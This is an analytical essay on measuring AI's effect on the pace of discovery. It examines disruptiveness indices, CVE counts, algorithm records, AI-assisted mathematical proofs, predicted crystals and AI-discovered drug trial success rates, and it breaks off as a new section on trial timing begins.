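Wu and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2023 study, list 105 studies of disruptiveness over time, and the large majority report a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations. One analyzed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak.

The number 105 overstates how much independent evidence there is. The team found the studies mainly by searching for works that cite four well-known papers on the index. At least 27 of them use SciSciNet or its source, Microsoft Academic Graph, so they may share the same missing references. Others cover car models, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music or Japanese woodblock prints, so they provide little evidence about physics. The studies based on patent text are more persuasive, because missing reference lists can't affect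 them.

The index for papers probably fell between 1945 and 2010, but by far less than 90%, and mostly in the earlier decades. Longer reference lists may explain some of the remaining decline. It is much less clear that scientists became worse at making breakthroughs, especially since the original study found a nearly constant number of highly disruptive papers. Even Funk called citations "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" in an interview with the science writer Nicola Jones (quoted in Curry 2026, *Meta Morsels 3*).

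### Scoring the words of a paper

Text-based novelty scores avoid the wait for citations, because anyone can calculate them the day a paper appears. Park and colleagues used several in the early version of their study. One, the number of different words in a year's titles divided by the total number of words, fell by 76.5% to 88% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. Another, the share of word pairs that no earlier title had combined, also fell. The most common verbs changed from ones like "produce", "form" and "measure" to ones like "improve", "enhance" and "use".

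Growth also distorts these scores. A text twice as long doesn't contain twice as many different words, so the first ratio falls as a field publishes more, unless researchers compare samples of equal size. New word pairs become scarcer as the archive of old titles grows. If the archive begins in 1945, every pair in that year's titles counts as new.

A novel combination of words isn't necessarily a good idea. A paper that combined terms from two unrelated fields would score well for novelty even if it contained no result. AI editing may lower scores by making papers' wording more alike, as with patents, but someone could also raise a paper's score by asking a chatbot for unusual phrases.

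### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

The most direct way to measure importance is to ask people who understand the work. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen did this in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (*The Atlantic*, 2018). They asked 93 physicists from leading departments to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang), and choose the more important contribution to scientific understanding in each pair. They collected 1,370 judgments and scored each decade by how often its discoveries were chosen over those of other decades.

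The 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists worked out quantum mechanics, scored highest. Every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s scored below the worst of those three, although scores partly recovered in the 1960s. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine showed perhaps a small improvement in the second half of the century. Since spending on research and the number of scientists had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was getting much less for its money.

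Paired comparisons have an advantage over grades because judges don't have to agree on what 7 out of 10 means. But they show only which discovery judges considered more important, not by how much. Physicists may also favor older discoveries, which they learned about as students and whose consequences have had a century to appear. The discovery of the neutron led to nuclear power, while the uses of a discovery from 1985 may still lie ahead. This bias would make the ratings decline even if every decade had been equally good. But it can't be the only influence, or chemistry and medicine would have shown the same decline as physics.

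A worse problem for measuring acceleration is that the Nobel committees reward only a few discoveries a year, however many deserve it. The survey therefore compares the best work of each period and doesn't measure how much good work there was. If the importance of a discovery is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best of 10 discoveries will score 91 on average, and the best of 20 will score 95. A field could therefore double its discovery rate and raise the average score of its prizewinning work by only 5%. The increase would be larger if a few discoveries were far more important than the rest, but the survey would still miss most of the extra discoveries.

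Nobel Prizes also come late. Collison and Nielsen's survey covers discoveries only through the 1980s because, by 2018, the physics committee had honored just three made since 1990. With the same delay, a survey of Nobel-winning work from the 2020s would not be possible until the 2050s.

### Scores for research that uses AI

A few of the studies in Wu and colleagues' inventory concern AI, with mixed results. One found that AI research papers had become more disruptive since 2014, and another found the same for economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. But a 2026 study of AI patents found that disruptiveness had declined over two decades in nearly every category. A 2025 study of 143,000 AI researchers found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive and less novel work. The increases may partly reflect how new the fields are, since Wu and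 colleagues note that exceptions to the general decline often occur in young or rapidly changing fields.

None of these results shows what happens when a biologist or a mathematician works with a chatbot. The standard index can't measure this yet because it needs five years of citations after publication. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a paper from December 2022 will get its full score in December 2027. The mathematics preprints of August 2026, a quarter of which acknowledged AI, will get theirs in August 2031. Researchers could use a two-year window instead, but most papers have few citations by then, so a handful of citations would determine the score.

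The long citation window also makes papers from before ChatGPT a less reliable baseline. A 2021 paper's score depends on authors who cited it up to 2026, many of whom had AI tools to help them find references. If those tools lengthened reference lists, they have already changed the scores of papers written without them. Comparing papers from before and after 2022 would mix AI's effect on research with its effect on citing.

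Comparing AI-assisted papers with others published in the same month and field would be safer, since the same later authors would cite both. The comparison still wouldn't show whether AI caused any difference. Researchers may use AI more for routine projects, in which case AI-assisted papers would score low even if AI had improved every one of them. The comparison also depends on knowing which papers used AI, and disclosure is incomplete.

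Expert comparison could give an answer sooner. A panel could compare pairs of recent results from the same field, without knowing which ones involved AI, and finish within weeks. To learn about the discovery rate, the organizers would have to draw the pairs from everything the field published, not only its celebrated results. The judges would still be guessing at the consequences, as most physicists would have been if asked about the uses of the neutron when it was discovered in 1932.

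## Counting solved problems, security flaws and faster algorithms

Some kinds of research end more clearly than others, with a proof of an open conjecture, a report of a previously unknown security flaw, or an algorithm faster than any on record. Other people can usually confirm these results without guessing at their consequences. Mathematicians and programmers were listing such results long before AI could contribute to them, so the lists provide a pre-AI baseline.

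METR's August 2026 note on the pace of discovery collects many of these lists and looks for a change of slope around January 2026, when METR thought AI's effects might start to show. For example, the slope changes if the running total of solved problems had been rising by two a year and then rises by five. METR counts discoveries from all causes, so it doesn't have to decide how much of each one was due to AI, but a steeper slope doesn't prove that AI caused the change.

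METR concluded that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and that mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat, but that algorithm records showed no clear acceleration. Its conclusion about mathematics was out of date within weeks. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR expects that its audit missed some mistakes.

### Security flaws

When someone finds a flaw that attackers could exploit, it normally gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). METR counted these entries for several widely used programs, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, and cURL, which transfers data between computers.

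| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Credited to AI in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 18 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 26 | 2.5 times |

AI accounts for much of the rise in the two small projects, but few of the Firefox and Microsoft entries credit AI. Firefox and Microsoft engineers may be using it without mentioning it. Microsoft wrote in July that its security updates would grow because AI was helping defenders find more problems. Companies may also be searching harder for flaws, with or without AI, because they fear attackers who use it.

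The number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, but the number known to be exploited in attacks rose by only 10%, according to the security company VulnCheck. The ratio of exploited to reported flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. One explanation is that AI mostly finds minor flaws. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the number of cURL flaws with higher ratings also rose, from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

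The number of exploited flaws is also an imperfect measure of how important the reported flaws are. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the figures for 2026 are incomplete. Defenders also look for flaws to fix them before anyone exploits them. If they used AI to find every dangerous flaw first, reported flaws would rise sharply and exploited ones would fall, which would make the new findings look unimportant.

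Even if all the new findings matter, the pace may not last. Suppose a program contains 200 undiscovered flaws, and each year its programmers add 6 and researchers find 6. If AI then lets the researchers find a quarter of the remaining flaws each year, they will find 50 in the first year, 39 in the second and 31 in the third. The number eventually falls back to 6 a year, because researchers can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them.

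### Algorithm records

METR also followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. Four of them show how different the records are:

- In the nanoGPT contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR found five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress.
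- In a similar contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, an AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Some earlier human improvements were just as large.
- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013. Only one accepted change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
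- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.

METR found this puzzling because, in January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and little computing power. If that was so easy, researchers should have been breaking records on many other problems too.

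But some of these records couldn't have shown a change by August. Gurobi's figures end in 2025, before METR's break point, and the matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, changes too rarely. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power ω. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value of ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 took it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. At that pace, the chance of no new record in seven months is about 77%. If AI had doubled the pace, the chance would still be about 60%.

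Stockfish is better evidence. Volunteers run 20,000 games between each development version and the same old opponent, on the same machine, so even a modest change in the rate of improvement should show up before long, but none has. NanoGPT's normal pace of improvement is so fast and uneven that AI would have to contribute a great deal to change the trend noticeably. Progress nearly stopped from January to August 2025 and has been regular since, possibly with unreported help from AI.

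The most important algorithmic results of the autumn would barely show on a chart of algorithm speed. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For decades, computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could do much better than n² steps for a list of n numbers. They also assumed that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points could not be done in much less than n³ steps. They used these two assumptions to prove that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves 1.6% of the steps, and the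 algorithm's overhead would probably far outweigh that saving. The result matters because a whole branch of theory was built on the two assumptions.

### Lists of open problems

For mathematics, METR looked at five lists of open problems. Three of them, by David Hilbert (1900), Stephen Smale (1998) and the Clay Mathematics Institute (2000), contain famous problems that are mostly very hard. The other two are more specialized. In 2026, AI had helped solve three problems on these lists by August, or two and a half if the solved half of a two-part question counts as half. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude found a counterexample to one of the three, the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list.

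The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 they had solved or half-solved three more, one apparently without AI. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and it was, because even at the earlier rate there would be about a one in nine chance of three or more solutions in that time.

The rate at which people solve problems on a fixed list also tends to fall even if their ability doesn't, because they solve the easier problems first. Researchers had solved 13 of the 78 computational geometry problems in the Open Problems Project by 2010 and have solved only four since. If the rate stays the same, the people working on the list have probably become more capable.

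Lists that keep growing have the opposite bias. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems run by Epoch AI, grew to 50 problems in July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Epoch removed three others that were too hard to verify or not notable enough. If a list grows from 20 problems to 50 of the same difficulty, AI systems will solve two and a half times as many without having improved. One way to avoid this bias would be to add a batch of problems every year, before anyone has tried them with AI, and compare how quickly AI systems solve each batch.

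The largest list METR used is Thomas Bloom's collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI systems have solved many of these problems in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much faster the problems are being solved than before. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited on Bloom's site, although Bloom warns against using the site as a record of when people solved the problems. By these dates, the rate of solutions had already increased in 2024, and METR couldn't explain why.

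"Open" on such a list means only that the person who keeps it doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems. It had actually found solutions that were already in the literature, and the executive deleted the post after a backlash, described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Finding a forgotten proof is useful but adds nothing new to mathematics, and a count of problems whose status changed from "open" to "solved" would have included all of these problems. OpenAI's solution of Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, however, was new. Bloom had listed that problem among the ten most important only weeks earlier.

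### September to November 2026

METR had excluded the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems as too sparse to be informative. Only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved since 2000. Two more were solved in the next three months.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. Its computer-checked proof shows that they can, because a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger result, in which the equations break down without any outside force.

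The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, gives the best possible limit on the error in estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

A computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, so checking a proof like this takes more than running a program. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ruled out this problem within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept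 a false proof. Sutherland (2026) also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, as described in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

These events change the conclusion about mathematics. If one Millennium problem is solved every 26 years on average, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year is about 1 in 1,400. Even if the true rate was three times as high and mathematicians had been unlucky, the chance is only about 1 in 160. The calculation assumes that the solutions were independent, which isn't quite right, because Alpöge took ideas for the Riemann proof from OpenAI's earlier results. Still, the increase is hard to explain by luck. A small rise in a discovery rate takes decades to detect, but one this large can show up within a year, even on a list of seven problems.

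Counting entries on a list can also miss some progress or count it more than once. The stronger Navier–Stokes result doesn't change the Millennium count, since the problem was already solved. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions, but it counts as only one entry. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Clay Institute's lists, so adding the three totals would count it three times.

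### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math*, which is the source of most of the figures below. They give the full solutions and the complete Lean proofs as percentages of the 372 problems.

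| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Problems reported as fully solved | about 234 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof by October 10 | about 156 |
| Results on an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems | 90 |
| Results of the greatest theoretical interest | at least 3 |

A headline could truthfully give any of these numbers, even though the largest count of output is 240 times the smallest count of discoveries. The number of manuscripts is the least informative, because OpenAI wrote nearly two per problem. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, one per problem. The model solved about 63% of the problems completely and another 27% in special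 cases. Solving a special case can be a big advance or hardly any, depending on which cases remain.

The success rate also depends on whether partial progress counts. The model made progress on 9.3% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 5.9%. These rates are much more useful than the totals, because anyone can raise a total by trying more problems. Failed attempts also affect the cost of a solution. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented an earlier batch of results around the start of August, put the cost of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) used to solve those ten problems at about $2,000. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumor that about 500 problems had been tried. If that was right, the $2,000 covers only the ten successes, and each failure cost as much as each success, then each solution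 cost about $10,000 rather than $200.

The same adjustment applies to October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, it used about 32 hours of computing per problem solved or advanced, which is still very little for research mathematics.

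Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two were wrong only because they depended on it. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but after a few days that rate mostly reflects how fast people can read the manuscripts rather than how many are correct.

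Computer-checked proofs are a better guide. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, estimated in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of papers had proof code. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The volunteers took great care over this step with the Riemann hypothesis, but they had only one statement to check, and here there are well over a hundred.

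Even if every result holds up, the release may partly reflect a one-off rise in the number of solved problems. Mathematicians had accumulated those 4,000 problems over decades, and OpenAI went through them with a new model in a single pass. Running the same model on them again would presumably solve far fewer new ones. A better model might solve several hundred more, though, and the results will prompt new questions.

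### Easy problems and disputed credit

Totals like 372 can also mislead if AI solves only the problems that suit it. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, and some must be much easier than they look, perhaps because few people have seriously tried them. An AI system that could solve only those would still produce an impressive list. About 21% of the October results are counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by showing a case where it fails. A computer might find some of these by searching long enough, but most of the other results are general proofs.

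The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best answer to this concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that people could previously ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that were easiest for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone for decades, so nobody selected it after the fact. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week before the proof still expected it around 2035. The proof shows that AI isn't limited to neglected problems, though a single problem can't show how AI would do on all the others.

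It is harder to say who solved what. Buckmaster posted about his and Alpöge's progress on Navier–Stokes hours before OpenAI announced its solution, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Both teams drew on a program that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that Buckmaster maintains OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of the unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen it.

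The dispute matters for estimating AI's effect but not for the discovery rate, since the problem was solved once, whoever gets the credit. If Buckmaster and Alpöge were about to solve the problem anyway, OpenAI's agents brought the solution forward by only a short time. But both teams used AI, so the useful comparison would be with how long mathematicians would have taken without it, which nobody knows.

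Credit for the Riemann proof is just as hard to divide. Alpöge describes steering the work toward a combination of two ideas, then being far outpaced by Claude near the end, in an area of mathematics that Alpöge hadn't mastered. A tally of "AI discoveries" would have to count this as one or zero. METR's approach of counting all solutions avoids that choice, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### How much a solution is worth

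Counting solutions gives every problem the same weight. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one remedy, in which mathematicians sort the problems into tiers of significance. Evaluators can then report how many problems AI solved in each tier without deciding how many minor problems equal a major one. The judgments are still subjective, but the mathematicians make them before learning which problems AI can solve.

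Usefulness outside mathematics would be a much stricter test. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. With a billion data points, it would save less than one step in a billion compared with the old algorithm. Aaronson nevertheless has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers could use them to do new things, some of which would be useful.

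That argument depends on somebody understanding the papers. Alpöge could have generated a written version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, so the announcement included only the Lean code. Two days later, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, described in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. The work met the standard of validated discovery within a day but had barely begun to meet the explanatory standard, although Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow soon.

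### Why some counts rose and others didn't

METR offers four possible reasons why AI has sped up some kinds of discovery more than others. The first is spending. Companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of AI use for it. But OpenAI's ten August results cost very little, even allowing for many failures, and METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that people had used many tokens on the nanoGPT contest with "not much coming out of it yet". Spending probably explains some of the rise in reported flaws, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

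Some fields may be harder for AI than others, but ease of checking can't explain the difference between AI's results in mathematics and its results on the chess engine Stockfish. A computer can easily check a proof in Lean, but it can also easily time a training run or play 20,000 games of chess. The popular idea that AI does best where a computer can easily check the answer does fit its results on Lean proofs and on security flaws, since an attack either works or fails.

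A simpler difference is the number of targets. The October model tried 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9% of them, which produced 372 results. At the same success rate, AI would be expected to improve fewer than one of METR's seven algorithm records, with about an even chance of improving none. The real odds surely differ between fields. But software contains thousands of undiscovered flaws and mathematics has thousands of open problems, many of which few people have worked on, while specialists have been improving Stockfish for over a decade. An AI system that succeeds only occasionally will therefore greatly increase a count of separate successes long before it speeds up progress on a given record. This would also explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues could do so well on five problems they chose without records being broken everywhere.

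METR's third candidate explanation is secrecy, which is plausible for AI research in particular. Google DeepMind has reported that its system AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Gemini, Google's AI model, by 23%. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 helped make the company's models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Companies have good reasons not to publish many gains like these. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing advanced AI, which may hold back outsiders working on public records. But secrecy doesn't explain Stockfish, whose developers share all their code, or the matrix-multiplication exponent, since a mathematician who lowered it would want everyone to know.

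The last candidate is data quality. Poor data explains why some records show nothing, as with Gurobi's annual releases and the rarely broken matrix-multiplication record. It explains the records as a whole less well, because Stockfish has some of the most careful measurements in METR's collection and shows no acceleration, while the Erdős solutions show a clear rise even though their dates are among the least reliable.

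## From candidates to confirmed and used results in materials and medicine

In November 2026, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, because a computer could check it. New crystals and drugs take longer to confirm, because somebody has to make and identify the crystal, or give the drug to patients and wait for the results. AI systems can suggest candidates much faster than people can test them in these ways. In materials research, predictions now outpace laboratory synthesis by orders of magnitude, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026).

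### GNoME's predicted crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered 2.2 million new crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023). An AI system called GNoME had predicted the crystals, but nobody at DeepMind had made them.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated over a billion candidates, mostly by altering known crystals, for example by swapping one element for a similar one. Neural networks estimated each candidate's energy and discarded most of them. The team then checked the rest with a slower physics calculation and used the results to train the networks for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that turned out to be stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. Both the prediction and the check were calculations, so the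 80% isn't a laboratory success rate.

A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds, containing the same elements in the same proportions, has lower energy. The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with what was already in the databases, but only 381,000 were still stable after the team also compared them with each other. Even that number is provisional, because later predictions could displace GNoME's crystals, just as GNoME's displaced at least 5,000 that earlier databases had listed as stable.

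Of the crystals GNoME predicted to be stable, 736 matched ones that other scientists had made independently. This is good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, but it doesn't show that GNoME sped anything up, because those scientists didn't use it. The share of correct predictions could be higher than the 0.2% these matches represent, because nobody has tried to make most of the other crystals.

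Merchant and Cubuk described the 2.2 million crystals as equivalent to about 800 years of knowledge, in a statement quoted by Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. That is 2,750 crystals a year. At that rate, the 381,000 stable crystals would represent about 139 years, and the 736 that somebody had made would represent about three months.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list from the perspective of chemists who make such compounds. They looked for entries that were new, could plausibly exist and might be useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that met all three conditions. About 11% of the 384,870 entries contain one of six radioactive elements. Three of these elements, including actinium, are available only in minute quantities, which means few people will ever want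 the 18,138 compounds that contain them.

They were more worried about disorder. GNoME's calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. One predicted compound has terbium and samarium in separate positions, but these elements are so alike that they would almost certainly mix at random at the temperatures chemists use to make such compounds. The result would be a variant of a structure chemists already know.

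Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. If a quarter of the entries had new structures, a random sample of ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time, so this sample alone can't rule out tens of thousands of such entries. A new compound with a familiar structure can also be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds, so a longer list of plausible compounds should help. But they consider the entries proposals, because a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful.

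### The A-Lab

On the day of GNoME's publication, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that their robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. AI models trained on published papers propose a recipe, and robots mix the powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Other models compare the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target. If too little of the target has formed, the system tries another recipe. Only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried worked.

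The problem was in the final step, identifying the product. The A-Lab's software counted a good match to the target as success, but an ordered crystal and a disordered one made of the same elements can scatter X-rays in almost the same way. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the 41 compounds, plus two that the group had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two thirds were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also show that known materials can't explain the measurements.

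Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, published in 2026, lowered the count to 36 of 57. They dropped one target because it had been in the training data by mistake, and four more because they couldn't tell from X-rays whether the compound was present. They stand by the other 36 after rechecking the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed that work. They now explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

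The two groups still disagree about some identifications, partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Even so, the corrected paper supports a claim that robots made about two intended compounds a day, which is a real advance in the speed of laboratory work, but it no longer supports a claim that the A-Lab discovered 36 materials.

### Testing predictions since then

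Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, reported that a team had since used GNoME's stability predictions to help make new chlorides, each containing four elements. This is one success, but calculating a success rate also requires a record of the failed attempts.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds listed as stable or nearly so in three large public databases (not GNoME's). They melted the elements together with an electric arc, heated some of the samples for another week, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered structures.

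| Condition | Compounds remaining |
|---|---|
| Predicted and attempted | 34 |
| Formed the predicted ordered structure or a close alternative | 8 |
| Not already reported as the same compound | 5 |
| New by the team's strictest standard | 3 |

Three successes in 34 attempts is 9%, but with so few attempts the underlying rate could be from about 2% to 24%. The rate also depends heavily on which compounds are chosen. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that worked within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported. Another team tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none.

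Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Disorder was again a common reason for failure. A separate AI model had given 14 of the 34 compounds more than a 50% chance of being disordered, and none of those formed as predicted. Of the 11 compounds with a low risk of disorder and good calculated stability, 8 had formed, compared with none of the other 23. The team derived this filter from the same 34 results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds. Still, it suggests that a shorter, better list of candidates would help chemists more than a longer one.

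Checking novelty also took work. The team needed a more thorough literature search to learn that three of its eight successes were already known. The same problem arose with MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for proposing crystals. Its developers presented the compound TaCr₂O₆ as a demonstration, but the synthesized form was disordered, as Juelsholt (2025) noted in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made that disordered form in 1971. AI may help more with checking novelty than with synthesis, since language models are good at searching old papers. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Claude for part of their search.

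AI has greatly increased the number of predicted crystals and has helped chemists make some new ones, but there is little sign so far that it has let them make new crystals faster. *Human and LLM Collaboration* finds that even automated laboratories haven't changed the overall pace of discovery and synthesis much.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Drug candidates must pass a more uniform series of checks. Phase I trials test whether a drug is safe, usually in a few dozen people. Phase II trials test for signs that it works in patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. By July 2025, 117 candidates developed with the help of AI had entered human trials, according to the tracker *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026).

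The best-known figures on how they do come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind those figures. More recent figures from the health-data company IQVIA, in Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, cover AI-enabled programs at small companies over the latest three years.

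| Trial phase | Jayatunga and colleagues, to 2023 | Roland, latest three years | Historical rate for all drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | similar to other small companies | about 40% |

Neither source has enough Phase III results to analyze. The Phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 trials would be just over 1%. But the choice of baseline matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells the public that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, which is only slightly below 75%. Roland avoids this problem by comparing AI-enabled programs with others at companies of the same size. Roland calls the advantage substantial but doesn't give the figure for the other programs.

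The usual explanation for the pattern is that the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether the body tolerates and absorbs the molecule. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates and absorbs but doesn't yet reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target.

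The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin, because it rests on ten drugs. Even if AI had raised the true Phase II success rate from 40% to 60%, there would be about a one in six chance of four or fewer successes. A higher Phase I success rate is also valuable as long as the Phase II rate doesn't fall. If 50 of 100 ordinary candidates pass Phase I and 40% of those pass Phase II, 20 are left, compared with about 35 if 88 pass Phase I.

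That gain is real only if the two groups of drugs are otherwise alike, and they may not be. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely to begin with. A company that used older methods on the same targets might also do well in Phase I. Jayatunga and colleagues also included in the AI group old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and those have usually been through safety testing before.

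### Time saved before trials and time spent in them

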